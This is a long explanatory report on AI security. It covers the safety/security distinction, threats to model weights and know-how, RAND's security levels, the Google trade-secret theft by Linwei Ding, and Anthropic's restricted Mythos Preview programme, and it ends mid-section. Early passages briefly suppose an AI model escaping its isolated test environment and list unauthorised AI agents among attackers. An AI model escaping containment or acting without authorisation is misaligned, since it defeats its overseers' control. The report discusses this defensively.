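# AI security in industry, academia and government: threats, powers and the spread of norms

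## What AI security protects and how the three sectors differ

AI security protects AI systems, their components and the knowledge behind them from theft, tampering and misuse. It also covers harm that the systems do through their own unauthorised actions. Three kinds of organisation share the work. Companies build and sell the most capable models, universities train researchers and publish findings, and governments make rules, run intelligence services and use AI themselves. They face different attackers, hold different powers and have inherited different views of secrecy.

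The meaning of "AI security" has changed within about a decade. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers from the non-profit RAND, the security firm Irregular and several other bodies, recounts that early work dealt mostly with inputs that fool a classifier and with corrupted training data. This work protected small components with narrow jobs. As general-purpose language models spread after 2020, the field grew to include guarding the models themselves, judging whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with real tools.

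### Security and safety

People often use "AI security" and "AI safety" interchangeably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as wrong medical advice from a model with gaps in its training. Security concerns deliberate attacks, which require a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

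Their example comes from communications engineering. A sender who worries about noise on the line adds a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to check that the numbers match. This catches accidental errors but not an enemy who alters the message and computes a new checksum to match, so a sender who expects an enemy needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive well in ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to a hacker.

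The line between safety and security is less clear in practice. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts the prevention of malicious use as part of safety. AI agents are even harder to classify. Suppose a model gets out of the computing environment where developers test it, which is meant to be isolated. No human adversary is involved, so a strict test of intent makes this a safety failure. But the people who have to contain the model use isolation, access limits and logs, which are security tools, so Gekker and colleagues count containment as security. This wider usage fits the way organisations divide the work. Its drawback is that stronger containment does not explain why the model tried to get out.

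Security failures can also cause safety failures, and vice versa. A hijacked car can crash, and a model that accepts its inputs too readily is easier to manipulate. Openness that helps engineers find a fault can help an attacker find it too.

### What attackers go after

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which is why researchers at RAND described them in 2024 as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so they don't need to worry about this kind of theft, but someone may still circulate a doctored copy.

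Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique must still be used to build a model but can improve every later one if the thief has enough computers, data and engineers. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published could have made all their later language models more usable. Techniques are also hard to protect because some of the most valuable ones can be explained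 in a few sentences of conversation.

Attackers can corrupt training data so that the model learns something false, and they can sometimes work out from a finished model whether a particular record was used to train it. Computing infrastructure (chips, networks, data centres) is valuable in itself and also holds the model's weights. Users of deployed products may try to get round a model's safeguards, or query it systematically enough to build an imitation.

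The twenty specialists whom RAND consulted on algorithmic insights rated human intelligence operations, such as recruiting staff or getting them to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. These are expert judgements, which the researchers compiled from yes-or-no ratings, not a count of actual thefts. They suggest that a company could spend heavily on securing its servers and still lose the same secrets through its staff.

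A security team sets out its assumptions in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. Opportunists, who try whatever is left unsecured, usually rank lowest among the attackers. Criminals want money. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses legitimate access. A researcher who talks too freely at a conference is not an insider in this sense, but can leak just as much. States have the most patience and the largest budgets. Gekker and colleagues cite the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment, which identifies AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. The newest addition to the list is the AI agent that acts without authorisation, possibly against the computers it runs on.

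### Four questions about each sector

Industry, academia and government differ in what attackers want from them, what they can compel or refuse, what protection they can afford, and whose behaviour they influence.

| | What attackers want | What it can compel or refuse | What protection it can afford | Whose behaviour it influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | Weights, algorithmic insights, customers' data | Binds staff and customers by contract; may refuse to sell or release | High, but short of the most determined states | Customers, suppliers, rivals, research partners |
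| **Academia** | Unpublished results, data, contacts | May refuse grants and contracts; compels few outsiders | Low | Students, fellow researchers, future company staff |
| **Government** | State secrets, and whatever companies have confided | Legislates, prosecutes and classifies; elsewhere it can only ask | Highest | Contractors, grant holders, companies under its law |

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, own most of what a foreign state would want to steal, and they can pay for substantial protection. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could use private money to secure itself against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years. Reaching SL5, the top of RAND's scale of security levels, would take at least five years and the help of national security agencies. The scale runs from protection against amateur attackers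 (SL1) to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states (SL5).

Part of the difficulty is that a company lacks the authority to run counterintelligence and has little access to classified warnings. The rest is that it has too little incentive, because each further layer of protection costs more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Irregular, which helped write the paper, has a stake in this argument because it sells security assessments to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias on that account. The point about incentives is ordinary economics and doesn't depend on who makes it, but the figures in years deserve more caution.

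Universities own few models that a state would want to steal. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites findings by Ahmed and colleagues that companies produced all ten of the largest models of 2023, and that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry. The second figure matters more for security, because students take the habits they learn in university laboratories with them into companies. Universities call the protective side of the work "research security", which covers rules and practices against theft, covert foreign influence and misuse of research.

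Governments can protect a building or a network better than anyone else, and they can punish offenders. They often know less about AI itself than the companies do. Two governments have set up bodies to test advanced models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Giving any tester a model before its release creates another place from which someone could steal it.

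### Open science, trade secrets and classification

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the classic account of academic culture, the American sociologist Robert Merton inferred four norms from what scientists praised and condemned. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whatever the nationality or standing of the person who makes it. "Communism", in the sense of common ownership, means that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only recognition. Disinterestedness rests on scrutiny by colleagues, which deters cheating whatever a scientist's private motives. Organized skepticism requires scientists to withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence.

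Merton wrote that secrecy is the "antithesis" of common ownership. Security measures can also conflict with universalism, as when a university screens partners by country. Merton saw that conflict arising in times of international strife and gave the example of 1914, when eminent German, French and English scientists disparaged one another's science along national lines.

Researchers vary in their commitment to these norms. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports a survey in which only a small majority showed commitment to common ownership, universalism and skepticism. Answers on disinterestedness were more mixed, and a small majority thought researchers should change their interests to get funding. Academics can therefore appeal to openness as an ideal in arguments about security, but it is a weaker guide to what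 any one of them will do.

Commercial secrecy has its own legal basis. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. A company that neglects its security may therefore lose its legal claim as well as its secret. Knowledge in an employee's head can also qualify, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Publication ends a company's ownership of a secret, but it gives a scientist the only kind of ownership that Merton's norms allow. Merton called these two conceptions of ownership incompatible, though some scientists, including Einstein, patented their work, sometimes to keep it available to the public.

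Governments keep information secret because its disclosure could damage the nation. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office helps to administer, sets the rules. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, and they must be able to identify or describe that damage. To read it, a person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, so rank or clearance alone is not enough. Information remains classified after a leak, whereas a trade secret loses its status once it is widely known.

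The classification system cost $8.8 billion in fiscal 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. It also has limits that matter for AI. Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A training method that a company developed with its own money normally can't be classified, even if a foreign state wants it. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. US export law has a comparable exemption for fundamental research, whose results researchers ordinarily publish.

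Security researchers have developed coordinated disclosure as a compromise between these cultures. Whoever finds a flaw tells the system's owner first, then publishes the finding for the scientific community after the owner has had time to fix it.

### Academic and industrial practice in AI research

Houssard used Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their software, to test whether academics have taken on the habits of the companies that now dominate AI research. From about 130,000 entries, the study drew some 9,250 papers on computer vision, language processing, classifiers and the older field of expert systems. Purely academic teams wrote 79.5 per cent of them, mixed teams 15.5 per cent and purely industrial teams 5.1 per cent.

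Academic teams covered a wider range of topics than companies did, and 23.2 per cent of their papers went on to full publication, compared with 4.7 per cent of industrial papers. Academic papers were also cited more than purely industrial ones. Companies put more effort into their code, which was better documented, had more contributors and received more approval from users of GitHub, the site that hosts most of it.

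The mixed teams did best by both measures of success, but their topics resembled those of the companies, and they fully published only 14.3 per cent of their papers. Houssard borrows a term from earlier sociologists and calls this "asymmetrical convergence", meaning that the two sides draw closer, mainly to the benefit of industry.

That reading is plausible, but the study's design cannot establish it. The study compares groups of teams and does not follow academics before and after they start working with a company, so the researchers who joined mixed teams may already have shared industry's interests. Houssard discarded large parts of the data where authors could not be matched conclusively to institutions. The comparison of how teams divide their coding uses 100 popular repositories (stores of project code) from academic teams and 100 from teams with at least one industrial author. The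 difference in time to publication across all three groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

A more basic limitation for security is that the sample includes only open papers that come with code, so it excludes any work that a company or university kept private. The study supports the view that academic publishing habits have survived, but it cannot show whether academics have become more secretive.

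### Bodies between the sectors

Some organisations belong to none of the three sectors, or work for several at once. RAND brings together AI companies, government security experts and academics to specify what SL5 would require in practice. Non-profit evaluators examine AI companies' models from outside. Contractors such as Irregular test systems for both companies and governments, and so carry methods from one client to another. They also help write the standards. Irregular's page *Securing AI Model Weights* lists the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the 2024 RAND report. Contractors' practical experience helps them define good protection, but they have a conflict of interest when they also sell the assessment.

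Open platforms also connect the sectors. Houssard notes that academics and companies both use Hugging Face to host models and GitHub to share code. An attacker who tampers with a popular project on either platform can reach a university laboratory and a large company at once, and neither controls the platform's defences.

### How a security norm spreads

A security norm is a practice that organisations in a field expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. By Merton's test, people confirm that a norm exists when they condemn a breach of it. If a developer skips a precaution and nobody in the field objects, the precaution was not a norm.

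Law is the most direct route because it binds even organisations that would rather not comply, whereas contracts and funding conditions bind only those that want something in return. A government can make security a condition of purchase, and Gekker and colleagues suggest purchasing commitments tied to verified levels of protection. A funder can attach similar conditions to a grant, which gives it strong influence over a university with few other sources of money but very little over a frontier developer.

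A company can refuse an official request without penalty. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release; earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the policy as collaboration with the private sector. A company may still comply to win government business or to make a binding law less likely, and if enough companies comply, others start to be expected to explain a refusal.

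Incidents can change practice even if no one in authority acts. But other organisations can learn from an incident only if the victim discloses it, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second among the priorities they considered, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

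The last route is professional imitation. Researchers change employers, contractors reuse their methods, and security teams copy what a respected competitor does. This works best for measures that impose little burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the lower levels of protection for algorithmic insights largely match what many frontier developers may already be doing. Their upper levels include shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures slow research, so if one company adopts them alone, its rivals have a reason not to follow.

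## How companies protect model weights and know-how: RAND's security levels and the Google theft

The protection a company needs depends on who might steal from it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore considers the attackers first and then the defences needed against them. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups that range from guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws to bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. The researchers included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, or if enough of the experts they consulted judged it feasible.

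The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes, each with all the abilities of the class below it. For each class, they asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each attack was to succeed in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. They then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks.

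Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 (probably infeasible) for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for state agencies. A company needs to defend against those eight only if it is worried about states, and RAND's researchers thought that many companies might not have considered these attacks.

The levels are cumulative, and the table gives a small selection of the measures at each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
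|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, automatic detection of unusual activity, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
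| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four layers of defence |
| **SL5** | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers of defence |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A company can meet every SL2 recommendation and still have no plan for a dishonest employee, which RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people who can access the weights and makes them use a restrictive software interface, so that researchers can work with a model but would find it hard to copy. These measures also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

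RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people (31 according to its conclusion), 14 of them senior staff at frontier developers. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a top-priority state operation. Several national security experts told RAND that most such operations never come to light, so public evidence can't settle the matter. The lower levels are close to established good practice, whereas SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses about what would be enough. RAND offers its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard that companies could claim to meet.

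### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

Model weights are very large, running to terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, so a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast data can leave. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, and the security team would have that long to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

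RAND chose to begin with weights partly because a model's design is harder to protect. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster all have to know the details.

RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks, again in nine groups, and propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what the job requires and few people hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary corporate security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate compartments, controls on insiders and a segmented network. At ISL4 and ISL5 a company would need to use isolated facilities, vet staff intensively, and restrict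 remote work and travel.

Under the framework, companies choose what to protect. A developer might protect one valuable training method at ISL4 and most of its other work at ISL2. This keeps costs down, but the company has to recognise a valuable idea before many of its researchers have discussed it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took know-how rather than model weights. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until May 2023, copying more than 1,000 files in total. The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of chips together,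 the software that assigns work to them, and a custom network card.

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, at about $14,800 a month. He spent almost five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and in November Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A company document he circulated that month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

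Google first noticed Ding's uploading in December 2023, after he uploaded more files on 2 December, this time from China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

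Around 29 December Google learned of the investor pitch. It suspended Ding's network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators found that a colleague had helped him appear to be at work in the United States in early December while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets, involving more than 500 files according to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In February 2025 prosecutors raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign state. At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to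 Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

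On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand. His ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, said the trial evidence pointed to a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

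On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Reports differ on his fine, which is $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

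### Which measures should have caught the theft

Google had more than basic defences, and prosecutors described them in the indictment to show that the files qualified as trade secrets. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. It required two-factor authentication, restricted the relevant files to staff whose work involved them, and automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to countries including China. Software and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as a login from one place and a door-badge record from another. Most of these measures correspond to SL1 and SL2 on RAND's scale, and the search for suspicious patterns resembles an SL3 measure.

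The access controls of the lower levels could not have stopped Ding, because he was allowed to read the files. Logging eventually exposed him, but Google found the first uploads more than 19 months after he made them in May 2022. A log only protects a company if software or a person picks out the relevant entries, which is the purpose of the automatic detection and insider-threat programme at SL3. RAND designed those measures for weights, though. ISL3, with its controls on insiders and its separate compartments, is the closer match for documents.

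Tighter limits on which employees could see which files might have made the theft smaller. Ding's job was to make graphics processors run efficiently, but he also took detailed specifications of Google's own chips, which are a different type. Google had already restricted these files by job, and Ding's job gave him access. A narrower rule might have excluded him, but engineers who build software for a data centre need to know a good deal about the hardware, and an outsider can't tell how much narrower the rule could have been.

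Google missed its easiest chance to limit the theft after it had detected a leak. On 8 December 2023 it knew that an employee, Ding, had sent confidential files from China to a personal account. It accepted his affidavit and, according to the indictment, searched his earlier activity only three weeks later. Evidence at trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the affidavit, less than two weeks before he resigned. An immediate search of the existing logs would probably have revealed the earlier uploads before he made that download, and it would have required no isolated building or special hardware.

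Google also relied on Ding to disclose his outside work. His contract forbade outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but he did not disclose his, and the colleague who covered for him told Google about doing so only when asked. SL3 includes a programme for staff to report security risks. The travel restrictions and intensive vetting of ISL4 might have drawn attention to Ding's long stay in China, but they would also affect every honest colleague with family there.

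RAND had not yet published its security levels at the time of the theft, so it would be unfair to fault Google for missing them. The comparison is still useful to other companies because it suggests that the controls most relevant to this kind of theft are in the middle of the scale. It doesn't show what Google changed afterwards, because the indictments only cover events up to the FBI's searches.

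### What only a government could do

Google could question Ding, lock his laptop and collect its own devices from his home, but it could not search the home or seize his personal devices. Although Google hosted the personal accounts that held the files, the FBI searched their contents, using a warrant. Only the state can prosecute and imprison people.

On 19 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, including two of its venture funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The statute, available on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, requires the president to impose at least five penalties from a list on each foreign entity that officials identify.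 No court has to find that the entity acted for a foreign state. The sanctions therefore reached people whom the criminal case had not, including an investor, and may do more than Ding's sentence to discourage others from funding a company built on stolen designs.

Governments also know things that companies don't. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. A warning that a foreign programme is recruiting chip engineers would help a security team decide whose uploads to examine first. State agencies can also vet people more thoroughly than employers can, and Gekker and colleagues want governments and companies to cooperate on vetting for sensitive AI work, among other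 things.

But the government also depended on Google, which detected and reported the theft and whose staff gave evidence. A company that feared embarrassment more than loss could have let Ding resign quietly, and the government would then not have used any of these powers.

### Why a company may stop below SL5

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost business, and would cost society as a whole, including the developer, $60 billion because the thief could also use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. These figures and those in the table are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

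| Step | Extra cost per year | Yearly chance of theft | Developer's expected saving | Society's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SL2 to SL3** | $0.1 billion | Falls from 35% to 20% | $0.75 billion | $9 billion |
| **SL3 to SL4** | $0.4 billion | Falls from 20% to 10% | $0.5 billion | $6 billion |
| **SL4 to SL5** | $2 billion | Falls from 10% to 2% | $0.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

Each saving is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss. In the last row, this gives the developer 0.08 × $5 billion, or $0.4 billion. The first two steps save the developer more than they cost, so a sensible company takes them. The third would cost $2 billion a year and save the company only $0.4 billion, so the company stops at SL4, even though society would gain a net $2.8 billion from SL5. A public subsidy of just over $1.6 billion a year would make SL5 worthwhile for the developer and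 still leave everyone else better off.

Making the developer legally liable for the full $60 billion could in principle achieve the same, but the victims would have to trace the harm back to the theft, and a company can't pay damages beyond its assets.

The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the wider loss. If the total loss were below $25 billion, SL5 would not be worth its cost even to society. People who disagree about SL5 may therefore agree about security but disagree about how much damage a stolen model could do. RAND's levels don't settle that question, because they match defences to attackers and do not specify which models need which level.

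### Getting to SL5

RAND generally advises companies to get the measures for one level working well before investing in the next. But some SL5 measures may take years to put in place, so a company that has to climb several levels quickly may need to start the slowest ones while still working on lower levels.

The SL5 Task Force, a project within an American non-profit, wants US developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security officials, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The organisers expect that, on the present course, AI will be doing AI research by itself before any company reaches SL5.

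The first revision of a draft SL5 standard, from 2026, is meant to keep it possible to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare: constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organisation with the right staff and skills. A company can't quickly turn a finished data centre into a shielded one or replace thousands of chips from a supplier it has stopped trusting. So the drafters want companies to start on the slow items now and decide later whether to activate SL5. They also note where private measures may fall short and a government might have to step in.

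Preparing a site that could later support SL5 makes more sense than demanding SL5 at once, because it does not yet restrict anyone's research. But the developer must spend money on a building it might never fully use, and the calculation above suggests that few companies would do so unprompted. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because the equipment did not exist. It recommended developing a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and let them out only through a narrow interface designed for AI work.

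Gekker and colleagues ranked this secure module eighth among the ten most important projects for the field. They based their rankings on structured interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop, and scored each project separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. Permission systems for AI agents came third for importance, behind the deterrence strategy and information sharing. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a computer is working on them, came fourth, and joint investment by companies and government came sixth.

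More modest work ranks highest for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of trustworthy security tools and guidance comes first, followed by specifications for expert teams that test defences by attacking them, and then plans for responding to incidents. Information sharing again did well, in sixth place. The Ding case gives some support to incident planning, because with a plan for the day of the first alert, Google's investigators might have searched the old logs at once.

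The authors' conflicts of interest affect some of these results more than others. Two authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular sells the kind of testing that ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from the recommendations on agents. Neither company seems likely to profit much from a national deterrence strategy, so that ranking is easier to trust. But some 20 interviews and a workshop can only show what a well-informed group thought in 2026.

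### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

Several frontier developers have published policies under which they assess how dangerous a model's abilities are and commit to stricter safeguards as the danger grows. RAND cites two early examples, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023. The security part of such a policy often specifies the kind of attacker that the weights should be safe from. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies had no concrete plans for the security measures themselves, and it offered its levels partly as a blueprint.

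An outsider can read a company's policy and see which level it has announced for a new model, but it is much harder to find out how many people can access the weights or whether anyone acts on the alerts. Companies have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a full description would help an attacker, and RAND accepts that they can't responsibly publish everything. But it also points out that one security team's unusual view of the threat could harm people far outside the company. The Ding indictment, brought after somebody got past Google's internal controls, is one of the few detailed public accounts of such controls at a large AI developer.

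Specialists have no settled way to check whether a company meets a given security level. In 2026, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh among the things the field still needed to develop. An audit could cover one item already on RAND's SL4 list, repeated attempts by testers to steal the company's own weights. An auditor could confirm how often these attempts succeed without disclosing the testers' methods. The public would learn more from that than from a statement that the company meets a given level.

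### The cost to research

Strict security slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If only one developer adopts strict security, it may also lose its lead to a less careful rival, and the world's most capable model would then be less well protected.

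To protect weights, RAND proposes restricting what people can do with the file rather than how many people can use the model. If researchers can run experiments through an interface that prevents copying, a company can keep a large research staff while giving only a few people direct access to the weights. This makes SL3 much easier to accept, though RAND still expects SL4 and SL5 to require real sacrifices of convenience and efficiency.

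Know-how has no such neat solution, because researchers have to understand an idea to improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues can reply that each level brings some improvement and that a company need not apply the upper levels to everything. A developer could strictly compartmentalize the few methods whose loss would matter most and let staff talk freely about the rest. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how long rivals would take to discover those methods themselves. If they are likely to need only months, restricting conversation for a year is not worthwhile. The case is stronger for designs like those Ding took, which a competitor might need years to work out.

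## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who may use a dangerous model

A company can guard its model weights well and still cause harm by giving the wrong people access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American frontier developer, had to decide whom to trust with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. The same skills can help a bank repair its own code or help a criminal break into the bank. Anthropic kept the model off the market and shared it with organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

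### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners. They are the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device maker Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google trains frontier models itself, so Anthropic was giving a direct rival access to its strongest model. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

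Partners were to use the model for defence, by searching their own systems and the open-source software they rely on. They were also to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to such work.

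On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, a condition not mentioned in the April announcement.

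### What the partners found and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update that day. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic systems, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A new release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

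Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Far fewer flaws reached the last stage of the process than the first.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
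| Repaired | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, giving maintainers the usual 90 days for repairs. For some unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash will let Anthropic prove later what it knew without helping attackers.

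Maintainers had repaired only one in seven of the reported flaws, partly because much of the 90 days still remained. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches released without a public notice. But many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Large companies could assign staff to the new findings, but a small open-source project might have nobody free to fix the serious flaws reported to it.

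### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Anthropic stood to gain from describing its product as extraordinary. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear what role human helpers played.

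In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

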